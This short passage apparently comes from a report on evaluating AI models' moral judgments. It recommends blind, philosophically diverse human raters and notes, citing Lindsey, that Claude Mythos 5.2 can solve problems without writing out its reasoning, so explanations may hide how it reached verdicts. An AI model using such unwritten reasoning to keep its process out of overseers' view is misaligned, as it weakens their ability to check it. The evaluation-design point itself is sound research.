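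Human readers should compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, and should include people from more than one philosophical tradition. They will still see only what a model writes, and a thoughtful explanation may reveal less about how a newer model reached its verdict, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The drug-supply test avoids this problem because it uses only the verdicts.
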